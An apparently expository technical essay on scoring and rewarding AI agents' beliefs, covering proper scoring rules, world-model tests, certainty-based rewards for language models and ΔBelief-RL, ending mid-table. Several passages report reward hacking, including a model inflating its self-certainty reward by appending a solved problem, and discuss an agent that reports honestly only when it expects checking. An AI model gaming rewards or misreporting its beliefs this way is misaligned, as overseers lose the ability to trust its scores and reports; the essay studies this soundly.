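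*Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* shows that all suitable scoring rules rank forecasters the same way if the forecasters all use correct models, without estimation error, and if for any two of them one has all the other's information. The agents that report 0.5 and 0.85 meet these conditions, so every strictly proper rule ranks the second higher, but the agent that reports 0.99 does not meet them. In real comparisons, the rules sometimes agree even when the conditions aren't met. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) cites one study in which the Brier, spherical and log scores ranked forecasts differently, and another in which three rules ranked two sets of UK inflation forecasts similarly. A ranking that holds under several rules is stronger evidence than a ranking under one.

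### Easy states and self-gathered evidence

A belief score depends partly on how predictable the environment is. If the object is behind the left door 95% of the time, an agent can always report 0.95 without listening and have an average loss of 0.0475. This is much lower than the ideal listener's 0.1275 in the original example, even though the agent knows only one frequency. Raw scores from different environments are therefore not comparable.

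A common remedy is to measure improvement over a simple reference forecast, but the result then depends on the reference. Siegert illustrates this with forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009. The forecasts had a resolution of 0.079 kelvin when compared with the spread of temperatures over all the years, but only 0.043 kelvin when compared with a reference that used the previous summer's temperature. Most of the difference came from a warming trend that the second reference partly captured.

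A reinforcement learning agent's score also depends on which states it visits. Its actions determine those states, so a reward for accuracy gives it an incentive to seek out easy ones. Two agents with equally good world models can get different scores because one spent more time in easier states. To compare the models, a designer can give both agents the same recorded observations and score their reports.

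The agent's actions also determine how much evidence it has. In the table, a second sound lowers the ideal listener's loss from 0.1275 to 0.0856 with no change in its world model. The game Twenty Questions, in which a player identifies a secret item by asking yes-or-no questions, lets researchers study asking and learning separately. An ideal player who starts with 1,024 equally likely items can halve the list with each question. The log score of the player's belief then rises by 0.69 per question, from −6.93 to 0 after ten questions. A smaller rise could mean that the player asked poor questions or learned too little from the answers.

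*Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents*, a 2025 machine-learning workshop paper, measured the logarithm of the probability that language models assigned to the true answer after each turn of this game. Qwen3 models had trouble updating their beliefs even when the researchers controlled for the quality of the questions, but further training taught them to make coherent updates. The measurements also helped to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. If a model wins without becoming more confident in the true answer, it has presumably found some other way to win. A later study, *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), separated asking from learning by having Qwen3 models follow games in which another model, DeepSeek-v3.2, asked the questions. The probability that the Qwen3 models assigned to the true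 answer rose more in the games that ended in success.

Scoring only the final answer would miss all of this, and Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) observe that most evaluations score nothing else. *BayesBench* compares language models' beliefs with those of a rational updater at every turn.

### Accurate next steps from an incoherent map

Even a turn-by-turn score can be high when the model doesn't track the state of the world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) gives the example of a game in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. Each column holds 1,000 disks, and a move is legal unless its column is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7, and keeps no record of the game, predicts a legal move in more than 99% of board positions. A proper scoring rule would hardly help reveal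 this, because if the players choose at random among the open columns, 1/7 is exactly the right probability until the first column fills up.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the rules if it is exactly right about which next steps are legal after every possible history. The game shows that a model can be nearly right about next steps without coming close to recovering the rules. Their tests therefore compare whole histories. The compression test checks that two histories leading to the same state allow the same continuations. The distinction test checks that two histories leading to different states differ in at least one continuation. In the two-door example, a coherent agent gives the same report after "left, right" as after "right, left", and a different one after "left, left".

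The main experiment used taxi trips in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. The researchers wrote each trip as a start, a destination and a list of turns. They then trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next turn. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks. After training, the researchers forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal one that still left a way to reach the destination.

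| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression (best 1) | Distinction recall (best 1) | Valid routes, no detours | Detour at 1% of turns | Detour at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | About 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | About 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | About 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The usual tests did not reveal the problem. All three networks almost always predicted a legal turn, and a simple probe could read the current intersection from their internal activity more than 90% of the time. But when the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. To test whether occasional slips could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's own error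 rate. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one.

The results do not show that training on predictions always produces an incoherent model. The network trained on random walks, which saw far more varied routes, handled detours well until they became very frequent. In the board game Othello, a network trained on artificial games did well on both compression and distinction, while one trained on championship games did badly. The measurements also depend on the researchers' cut-off, which counted a turn as allowed if the network gave it a probability above 1%. They tried other cut-offs, and *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a test without one. Still, networks with nearly identical next-turn accuracy differed greatly in how they handled detours.

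The same gap appeared in general-purpose language models of the time. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle that had a single solution. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers for the two sets about which further clues were allowed. Its compression score was 0.21.

A follow-up paper by Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, examined how a network extends what it has learned to a new task. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square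 of their distance. The search instead produced a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, such as nested cosines of a single mass. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

This experiment measures how a network learns a new task, which is not quite the same as measuring what it already represents. A network could represent the masses and distances and still fail to use them when it learns about forces. The test is still useful for prediction, because the researchers found that networks that did better on their general version of it learned new questions about Othello boards more successfully.

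### More accurate for which questions?

When researchers in the 2025 study trained an Othello network to reconstruct the board, its reconstructions were often wrong but still had exactly the right set of legal moves. The network had kept the distinctions that its original task required and lost others.

One could object that this is all anyone can ask of a world model. A tide table and a street map are used to answer different questions, so it makes no sense to ask which is more accurate overall. Averaging accuracy across questions requires someone to choose the questions and their weights, so no model is the most accurate independently of those choices. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) similarly accepts that models may represent different parts of the world in different detail, depending on what is useful for prediction and decisions.

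It is natural to test an agent's beliefs on the questions that affect its decisions, which may not be the easiest to score. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (2026) cites tests of models that predict video for agents in simulated environments. In these tests, success was predicted far better by how faithfully a model responded to the agent's actions than by how accurately it predicted individual pixels. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues on similar grounds that accurate states and transitions may matter more than accurate pixels. But a designer cannot simply list the relevant questions in advance, because they depend on what the agent does, which depends on its model.

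The objection holds for rankings but not for the taxi networks, because a detour raises the same question as before, which turns are legal, at an unusual point in a route. A high score is evidence about questions like those the designer asked, in states like those the agent visited. The designer can widen this evidence by asking questions whose answers must be consistent with each other. For example, after one sound from the left, the ideal belief that the next sound will also come from the left is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745. An agent that has only memorized "say 0.85 after a sound" cannot work this out.

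### What competent action reveals

An agent can report accurate beliefs without acting on them, for example if one part of it writes the reports and another part chooses actions without using them. A designer can also infer a world model from the agent's actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is possible for any agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals.

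The researcher offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot's move east succeeds 90% of the time. The researcher lets the robot choose between two goals, succeeding in more than k of 20 attempts at the move or succeeding in at most k. The robot's first action shows which goal it has chosen. The best choice is "more than k" for every k up to 17 and "at most k" from 18 onwards. A robot that switches at that point behaves as if the move succeeded about 18 times in 20. By repeating this for every state and action, the researcher can recover the whole transition function without looking inside the agent.

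The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent sees the state in full and can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. For every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the recovered value is then at most

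√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate of a transition probability of 0.9 is within about 0.045 of the true value. For a transition probability of 0.01, the error can be as large as 0.015, which is more than the probability itself. A capable agent may therefore have learned nothing about rare events. A second theorem in the paper shows that an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action can act perfectly without revealing any transition probabilities.

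Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error in the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives the separate proof needed when some states are hidden from the agent. The proof also covers agents that choose at random, as long as δ is below one half. That limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the two bets would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing about its world model.

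The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the agent can achieve these goals by moving at random after its first action, so it needs to know the transition probability but not which state it is in. It may achieve a goal without knowing it. If the goals instead concerned what the agent observes, it could act perfectly without knowing the underlying world. Penalties for taking too long might also make the theorem false. The result therefore concerns whether an agent's choices reflect how the world changes, not whether the agent knows which state it is in, which is what a belief score measures.

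Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the agent's policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The method can also miss an accurate world model if the agent plans badly and fails at the goals.

### Honest mistakes and false reports

An agent that reports 0.99 after one sound may have a bad world model, or it may believe 0.85 and overstate its belief. The average loss is 0.1471 in both cases, and the miscalibration and resolution are also the same. The agent's actions may show which explanation is right. Suppose it can only open a door now or walk away with nothing. Opening has an expected reward of 8.9 if the agent believes 0.99 and −6.5 if it believes 0.85, so it should open the door in the first case and walk away in the second. This test assumes that the agent wants the reward and is not choosing its actions to support a false report.

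An agent can achieve the best possible score while holding inaccurate beliefs. For example, training might correct only the report of an agent that believes listening is 70% reliable. After one sound, the agent would report 0.85 but still believe 0.70, and its loss of 0.1275 would be the lowest possible. A question outside the training might reveal the difference. If asked whether the next sound will also come from the left, the agent would calculate 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 from its own beliefs, instead of the correct 0.745. An agent that reports accurately only when it expects someone to check would be harder to detect, since it could answer every training question correctly.

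## Rewarding certainty instead of accuracy

A scoring rule compares a report with the true state, which the designer often cannot see. Uncertainty is easier to measure, because a belief's entropy depends only on the belief, so some designers reward an agent for being certain. This works if a program computes the belief exactly by Bayes' rule. But an agent that learns its belief, or chooses what to report, can earn the same reward by being sure of something false.

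### Rewards that depend on the belief alone

In an ordinary POMDP, the reward depends on the state and the agent's action. For example, the designer can reward the agent for opening the left door when the object is behind it. Such rewards cannot express the goal of knowing where the object is, because that goal favours neither door. Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, therefore let the reward be any function ρ(b, a) of the agent's belief b and action a, and called the result a ρ-POMDP. One of their examples is the search for a hidden object. An agent that has looked everywhere except in one place knows where the object is without having seen it, but a reward based only on the current state and action cannot depend on that knowledge.

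Araya-López and colleagues defend such rewards against the objection that information is always a means to some other end, so a complete description of the task would make the rewards unnecessary. They reply that designers often separate gathering information from using it. A surveillance robot's designer, for instance, may not know what the robot will find or how people will respond.

The usual choice for ρ is negative entropy, Σₛ b(s) ln b(s). In the two-door example, it is −0.693 at a belief of 0.5, −0.423 at 0.85 and 0 at certainty. Another common choice is information gain, the fall in entropy from one belief to the next. The gain from the first sound is 0.693 − 0.423 = 0.270. The gain from the second is 0.145 on average, but it is negative if the sound comes from the other side, because the belief then returns to 0.5. Without discounting, the gains over an episode add up to the starting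 entropy minus the final entropy. Information gain therefore rewards only how certain the agent is at the end, while rewarding the agent with negative entropy at every step also encourages it to become certain early.

Negative entropy is convex, which helps with planning. Araya-López and colleagues proved that if ρ is convex, the highest expected total reward is also a convex function of the belief. Many POMDP programs rely on this property to represent the function as the upper surface of a set of straight lines or planes. Negative entropy is curved, so the researchers approximated it with tangents. They proved a limit on the error, which shrinks as they add tangents at more closely spaced beliefs.

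### Paying for correct predictions

A designer who can see the true state during training can also let the agent guess the state and reward it for being right. *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions for Scaling Up Active Perception* (Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2020) analyses one such framework, the POMDP with information rewards, which Spaan and others had proposed. At each step the agent takes an ordinary action, such as switching on a camera, and also guesses the state. The guess does not affect the environment, but it earns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The best guess has an expected reward equal to the highest probability in the agent's belief, so the agent gains by finding evidence that makes it more certain.

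The paper proves that this framework is equivalent to a ρ-POMDP whose reward consists of straight pieces. Each piece becomes one possible prediction, and the reward for making that prediction in a given state is the piece's height where that state has probability 1. In the paper's example, the pieces are tangents to negative entropy at beliefs of 0.3 and 0.7. The resulting predictions earn −0.35 when right and −1.21 when wrong. Apart from rounding, these are ln 0.7 and ln 0.3, the log scores for reporting 0.7. With a tangent at every belief, the agent could report any probability and would receive its log score, which is how a convex function G generates a proper scoring rule.

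A reward of 1 or 0 for a guess is cruder than the log score. In *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards*, Satsangi, Lim and colleagues (2020) calculated how far its expected value, shifted by a constant, can fall below negative entropy. With n states the gap is at most ln(e + n − 1) − 1. This is 0.31 for two states and 3.62 for 100 states, which is large because entropy with 100 states only ranges from 0 to 4.61. The gap is widest when the agent is certain, so with many states the expected reward increases too little when the agent removes its last doubts. Designers can narrow the gap by changing the sizes of the rewards.

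A practical advantage of prediction rewards is that they don't require computing the agent's belief. In one experiment, a neural network learned to choose sensors for tracking people in a shopping mall, while another learned to predict where a person was. The first network received a reward when the second predicted correctly. This method requires records of people's true positions only during training.

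### Where certainty and accuracy part

Let p be the ideal belief given the evidence and q the belief the agent reports. The true state is s with probability p(s), so the expected log score is Σₛ p(s) ln q(s). The certainty reward is Σₛ q(s) ln q(s). If q = p, the two are equal. Yotam and Indelman (2023), in *Measurement Simplification in ρ-POMDP with Performance Guarantees*, write the entropy reward in the second form, as the expected logarithm of the belief when the state is drawn from that same belief.

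If q differs from p, the certainty reward exceeds the expected log score by Σₛ (q(s) − p(s)) ln q(s). With two doors, and with p and q now standing for the probability of one of them, this becomes

(q − p) ln(q ÷ (1 − q)).

Suppose an agent hears one sound, which is 85% reliable, and becomes 99% certain of what it indicates. The formula gives 0.14 × 4.60 ≈ 0.64. The agent's entropy is 0.056, compared with 0.423 for an agent with the ideal belief, so the overconfident agent gets a higher certainty reward even though its log score is worse.

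| Agent | Certainty reward | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| Always reports 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Reports 0.70 for the side of the sound | −0.611 | −0.484 |
| Reports 0.85 for the side of the sound | −0.423 | −0.423 |
| Reports 0.99 for the side of the sound | −0.056 | −0.699 |
| Reports 0.99 for the left door without listening | −0.056 | −2.308 |
| Reports 0.99 for the side opposite the sound | −0.056 | −3.916 |

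The last three agents earn the same certainty reward, although one follows the evidence, one ignores it and one contradicts it. If listening carries a penalty, the agent that never listens earns the highest total reward, so a reward intended to encourage gathering evidence discourages it.

The certainty reward is improper because it equals the height of G at the reported probability, whatever the true state, so an agent always maximises it by reporting complete certainty. A proper rule instead uses the tangent to G at that probability, evaluated at the true state. If an agent is underconfident, such as the one that reports 0.70, moving towards certainty at first improves its log score too. Once the report passes 0.85, moving further raises the certainty reward but lowers the log score.

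None of this can happen if a program computes the agent's belief from the correct model and the agent can't control the computation, because the agent can then reduce the belief's entropy only by finding evidence. Approximations can bring back a version of the problem. In *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning*, Thomas, Hutin and Buffet (2021) study planners that represent each future belief by a sample of states. A sample containing only one state has zero entropy, however weak the evidence. They warn that such a planner can waste time exploring options whose rewards it has overestimated. They fix this by adding several states to the sample on each visit, and prove that the planner's estimates then approach the correct values as long as ρ is continuous.

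### Expected free energy as a belief reward

In active inference, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience, an agent chooses actions that minimize its expected free energy. This quantity is lower when the agent expects outcomes it prefers and when it expects to learn something. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) proves that, for certain tasks, minimizing expected free energy is the same as solving a ρ-POMDP that adds expected information gain to the ordinary reward. Designers usually tune the weight of such a bonus for each task, but the theory fixes it at exactly 1, with information measured in natural logarithms.

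The proof covers tasks in which the agent gathers evidence and then makes a final choice, with a fixed planning horizon and no discounting. An extension covers tasks such as inspecting a structure, where the agent moves around but neither moving nor testing changes the hidden state. Both assume that the agent knows the correct model of its environment and updates its belief exactly by Bayes' rule. If either assumption fails, the gain in the formula is what the agent's model predicts, which may not be what the evidence justifies. When the researchers misstated the tests' accuracy to their agents, overestimates did more harm than underestimates because they led the agents to make their final choice too soon.

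With a correct model, the bonus helped most when the agent had to choose among several sources of evidence. In a diagnosis task with four conditions and two tests, the agent with the bonus was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 89.2% for an agent that planned equally far ahead using only the ordinary reward. In the tiger problem, where listening is the only source of evidence, both agents were right about 99.5% of the time. An agent rewarded only for information opened the right door 50.1% of the time, because it had learned where the tiger was but received the same reward whichever door it opened.

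The weight of 1 is not always a good choice. In 100 randomly generated two-state tasks, it came close to the best achievable reward in 9% of cases when the agent planned one step ahead and in 32% when it planned three. How well a weight of 1 works also depends on the units of the ordinary reward. Multiplying every reward and penalty in a task by ten would not change the task, but the information bonus would count for a tenth as much relative to them.

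### Language models trained on their own certainty

Language models do not meet the assumption of exact Bayesian updating, because training can change their probabilities directly. Developers normally train models to solve mathematical problems by rewarding correct answers, which requires an answer key. In 2025, several groups tried replacing the key with a measure of the model's own certainty. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five such rewards on one small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

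| Reward | What earns more | What went wrong in training |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Next-word probabilities far from an equal spread over the vocabulary | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Majority vote | Matching the most common of several sampled answers | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Probability | A high product of the probabilities of all words in the response | Responses became too short |
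| Entropy (two versions) | High average certainty per word | Responses became repetitive |

The last two kinds of failure come from the formulas. Each additional word multiplies the product by a number below 1, so shorter responses get higher rewards. The average per word is high if the model keeps repeating words it can easily predict.

Models can also learn to manipulate self-certainty. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced Intuitor, a method that trains models on this reward. The paper reports that when a fixed copy of the original model calculated the reward, the model being trained learned to inflate it after about 100 steps by adding an already solved problem to its answer. The researchers saw no such reward hacking when the scoring model changed along with the trained one. Training also made self-certainty better at separating the model's correct answers from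 its incorrect ones.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, found that with longer training on certainty rewards, most models improved for about 20 steps and then got worse, sometimes ending below their starting level. They examined the answers of one model, Qwen2.5-3B, to 500 mathematical problems. Over the first 20 steps, the number of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 260 to 288, but the number of correct answers in any format barely changed, from 291 to 289. The early gain was therefore almost entirely in formatting. After 40 steps, the number of correct answers in any format had fallen to 235 according to the paper's stated total, or 261 according to its own breakdown. The paper apparently swapped the totals for right and wrong answers.

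Zhang and colleagues describe this as a shift from underconfidence to overconfidence. As evidence, they show that words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of mind, became rarer. In Qwen3-1.7B, their frequency fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps. This suggests that the models reconsidered less, but it doesn't directly measure calibration.

He and colleagues explain the pattern with a theorem about majority voting. Let m be the probability that the model gives its most common answer. If the model adapted fully to the current reward, the new probability would be

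m′ = m e^(1/β) ÷ (m e^(1/β) + 1 − m),

where β is the strength of a penalty for departing from the current policy. With β = 1, a probability of 0.60 would rise to 0.80, then 0.92, then 0.97. Real training steps are smaller but go in the same direction. The correct answer does not appear anywhere in the formula. As long as the most common answer stays the same and each step makes it more probable, the model ends up giving it every time, whether or not it is right. The authors extend the analysis to the other rewards in the table.

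Their experiments fit this account. When they trained the model separately on each of 25 problems with an entropy reward, its preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, training strengthened the initial preference. In a larger experiment on a standard set of math problems, training on majority-vote answers at first matched or beat training on the correct answers, but later the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings they found, performance collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

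### When certainty rewards help

These methods can be useful because confidence often goes with correctness. Suppose that each question has two possible answers, and that the model gives its favourite answer 60% of the time. If its favourite is right on 70% of the questions, the model is correct 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of the time. Training it to always give its favourite raises this to 70%, even though the training never uses the correct answers. If the favourite were right on only 40% of the questions, the same training would lower accuracy from 48% to 40%.

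However, training can improve a model's answers while making its beliefs less accurate. In the first case, the ideal probability for the favourite is 0.7, but training moves the model's probability from 0.6 to 1. Its average Brier loss falls from 0.22 to 0.21 as the probability reaches 0.7, then rises to 0.30 as it reaches 1. This training helps people who need only an answer but harms those who need to know how far to trust it.

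This simple model explains early gains and overconfidence, but not why accuracy later falls. This may be because training on one problem changes a language model's behaviour on others. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes collapse to this coupling and finds that it is more likely with larger training sets and with models that start out less certain. Zhang and colleagues found that less certain models also had the most to gain. Models already trained to follow instructions started with lower entropy and improved little. Qwen2.5-Math, which had been trained on large amounts of mathematical text, avoided the usual decline and kept improving throughout their experiment.

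The coupling can also help. He et al. trained a model on six separate problems, and for most of them the answer with the highest reward was wrong. But the model's answers to two problems outside the training set changed from wrong to right. They recommend certainty rewards for small, specialized sets of problems, where they did not see collapse. These sets can include the questions a model has to answer at the time. They also suggest using the number of steps before collapse as a quick measure of how well a model's confidence matches its correctness, and so of how much it would gain from training on correct answers.

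Another approach is to reward certainty more selectively. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare the certainty of several responses to the same question at several points, and reward a response only if enough of the comparisons favour it. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the final model was on average 4.71 percentage points more accurate than the best version trained with Intuitor. The selection makes certainty a better guide to correctness, but the reward still comes from the model's own probabilities.

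He and colleagues expect better results from rewards that depend on something outside the model. Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, a computer can run a program against tests or check a mathematical proof line by line. Ordinary text also provides true outcomes without human labels, because a model's prediction of the next word can be compared with the actual word. In the team's preliminary experiments with checkable problems, performance kept improving without the collapse seen with certainty rewards.

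## Paying an agent turn by turn for correct beliefs

A simulator stores the true state throughout the task, so a designer can compare it with the agent's belief after each turn instead of waiting until the end. This helps with credit assignment, which means working out which of an agent's actions led to success or failure. Suppose an agent asks twenty questions and then guesses wrong. A reward based only on the final guess gives its good and bad questions the same credit, whereas a reward based on the belief after each answer can give the good ones more. Some designers reward an agent when its belief moves towards the truth, and others reward it for describing the current state correctly.

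### Rewards for moving towards the truth

*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* introduces ΔBelief-RL, a method that trains language models to play Twenty Questions by rewarding changes in belief. After each answer, the training program calculates the probability b that the model would give to the true secret word if asked for it at that point. The model doesn't state this probability, and it doesn't see the secret word. The basic reward for turn t is

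ln bₜ − ln bₜ₋₁.

A question earns a positive reward if its answer makes the model more confident in the right word, and a negative one if the answer makes it less confident.

In the two-door example, an agent with the ideal belief starts at 0.5. A correct sound raises its belief in the true door to 0.85, for a reward of 0.531. A misleading sound lowers it to 0.15, for a reward of −1.204. The average is 0.85 × 0.531 − 0.15 × 1.204 = 0.270, which is also the information gain from the first sound. Overconfidence lowers this average to −0.006 for an agent whose belief jumps to 0.99 after one sound.

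Over an episode of n turns, the rewards add up to

(ln b₁ − ln b₀) + (ln b₂ − ln b₁) + … + (ln bₙ − ln bₙ₋₁) = ln bₙ − ln b₀.

In the sum of the rewards, the log score of every belief between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The total is the final belief's log score minus the starting belief's. The logarithm matters because changes in the plain probability would add up to the linear score, which rewards overstatement.

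Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed rewards of this form in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). They were studying reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to speed up learning. They gave each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and added γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the agent moved from s to s′, where γ is the factor that discounts rewards for each step of delay. They proved that this addition never changes which policy is best. The extra rewards cancel as above, and the potential is zero once the episode is over, so every policy receives the same extra total from a given starting state. An agent that moves in a circle loses any extra reward it gained along the way.

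The ΔBelief reward has this form, with γ = 1 and ln b as the potential. However, the potential does not return to zero when the game ends, so the agent keeps the log score of its final belief. This changes the task slightly, because the agent is rewarded for ending with an accurate belief as well as for winning. In Twenty Questions these aims mostly coincide. The theorem also assumes a fixed potential, but training changes the network that supplies the beliefs.

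Because of this cancellation, only the last belief affects an agent's total reward, so an agent that plans ahead to maximize that total has no reason to keep its earlier beliefs accurate. ΔBelief-RL avoids this by crediting each turn only for its own change in belief and the outcome of the game. The training program runs 16 games with the same secret word and compares each turn's reward with the rewards at the same turn in the other games.

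### Counting gains but not losses

The researchers made one change to the basic formula. They clipped the reward at zero, which means that they replaced every negative change with zero. The full reward for a turn is

outcome of the game + λ × max(ln bₜ − ln bₜ₋₁, 0) − penalties,

where λ is the weight on the belief reward. They did not want to penalize the model for temporary losses of confidence, which even a good player will suffer when an answer is misleading. In two sample games with the secret word "honeycrisp", for example, the language model that answered the questions accepted "a type of tree or large plant" in one game and denied that the plant was a tree in the other.

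With clipping, the rewards no longer cancel. They add up to the overall change in ln b plus the sizes of all the falls along the way, so an agent whose belief falls and recovers earns more than one whose belief rises directly. The table shows this for the two-door example, leaving out λ and the penalties. This result comes from analyzing the formula, and the researchers did not report that their models exploited it.

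| Belief in the true door over time | Total without clipping | Total with clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.5, 0.85, 0.5, 0.85 | 0.53 | 1.06 |
| 0.5, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 | 0.53 | 1.73 |
| 0.5, 0.01, 0.85 | 0.53 | 4.44 |
| 0.5, 0.85, 0.5 | 0 | 0.53 |

A belief that rises to 0.85, falls back to 0.5 and rises again earns twice as much as one that rises once, although both end at 0.85. In the last row, the agent earns a reward even though its belief ends where it began. Ng, Harada and Russell describe a similar fault in a program that learned to ride a simulated bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for moving towards a goal but did not penalize it for moving away, so it learned to ride in small circles near the start.

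Clipping also removes the penalty for overconfidence. After one sound, an agent that moves to the ideal belief of 0.85 earns an average clipped reward of 0.85 × 0.531 = 0.45. Moving to 0.99 earns an average of 0.58, because the agent gains more when the sound is correct and loses nothing when it is misleading. The clipped log score is therefore improper even over a single turn. ΔBelief-RL computes the belief from the model's word probabilities, so the model can't earn this reward just by stating a higher number. But it could still learn to ask questions that make its beliefs change more than the evidence justifies.

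Several features of the experiment limit these problems. Each game ends after 20 turns, and the agent loses 0.05 for each turn, 1 for repeating a question and 5 for asking an invalid one. At the researchers' chosen weight of 0.1, the extra rise in the table's second row earns 0.053 but adds two turns, which carry a total penalty of 0.10. A fall and recovery over two extra turns increases the total reward only if the belief changes by a factor of more than about 2.7. Each turn is credited separately, so a question that lowers the belief earns no belief reward and no share of the later recovery, and training does little to reinforce it. The secret word is also hidden from the model, so it cannot deliberately lower its belief in that word in order to raise it again.

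The researchers also used clipping because, without it, large negative rewards swamped the reward for winning and training went noticeably worse. The raw changes in ln b ranged from about −22 to 24. Even at a weight of 0.1, a rise of 24 gives a reward of 2.4, compared with 2 for winning the game. At a weight of 0.5, the same rise would give 12, and training collapsed at weights of 0.5 and above.

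A designer could also limit the rewards by setting a minimum value for b before taking the logarithm. The rewards would still be differences in a potential, so swings would cancel. The minimum would have to be very small for a game like this one, because a rise of 24 means the probability of the right word grew by a factor of about 26 billion.

### How well the belief reward worked

The researchers compared ΔBelief-RL with StarPO, which used the same penalties and the same reward for winning but no belief reward. On secret words that the models had not seen in training, the larger model, with 4 billion parameters, won 33.7% of its games with ΔBelief-RL and 24.4% with StarPO. (Elsewhere the paper gives the ΔBelief-RL figure as 35.7%.) The smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, won 24.8% with ΔBelief-RL and 16.5% with StarPO. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model without this training, won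 14.4%.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the belief reward, because StarPO also differs in giving every turn in a game the same credit. The researchers ran a more direct test without reinforcement learning. At each turn, they generated eight possible questions, simulated the answers and chose the question that most increased the model's belief in the right word. Every model they tried succeeded more often. This method wouldn't work in a real game because it requires knowing the secret word, but the test shows that increases in belief can be used to identify useful questions.

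The effect on the beliefs themselves was less consistent. The larger model's belief in the right word rose more over a game after ΔBelief-RL than after StarPO. The smaller model's belief showed no visible difference between the two methods, although the model won 8 percentage points more games after ΔBelief-RL.

The models could use what they learned beyond the training game. When the researchers allowed 50 questions instead of 20, the larger model's lead over StarPO grew to 26 points. It also led by 28.5 points in a murder mystery and by 12.6 points in a city-guessing game. In one sample game, the model trained with ΔBelief-RL identified the Indian city of Ujjain in nine questions by asking about religion and culture. The model trained with StarPO took 16, mostly going through Indian states one at a time.

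*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* notes that the method needs a known correct answer during training. The method may also narrow a model's output in tasks with several good answers, because it treats only one of them as correct.

### Rewards for describing the state

A belief about a game board or a room includes many facts, so a single probability cannot express it. In *VAGEN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had agents put their beliefs into words. The agents ran on vision-language models, which process images as well as text. On each turn, the agent had to describe the current state, reason about what to do, predict the next state and then act. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, the agent might write that the box is below the player and predict that the box will reach the target.

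The simulator supplied the true positions as text, and a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, judged whether the agent's statements matched them. The reward for a turn was

βₛ × I(ŝₜ, sₜ) + β_w × I(ŝₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁).

Here ŝₜ and ŝₜ₊₁ are the agent's descriptions of the current and next states, and sₜ and sₜ₊₁ are the true states. In the simplest version, I is 1 if the judge accepts a description and 0 otherwise. Both weights were 0.5. Wang and colleagues first tried a program that measures how well a text matches an image, but it was not sensitive enough to exact positions.

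A yes-or-no judgement rewards only the agent's best guess, so it can improve descriptions but gives the agent no reason to reveal how sure it is.

The table shows average results over five tasks for a model with 3 billion parameters. The tasks were two grid puzzles, finding objects in a simulated home, controlling a robot arm, and writing code to reproduce a picture. The scores are success rates, except in the picture task, where they measure similarity to the original.

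| What the model had to write, and how it was trained | Average score |
|---|---|
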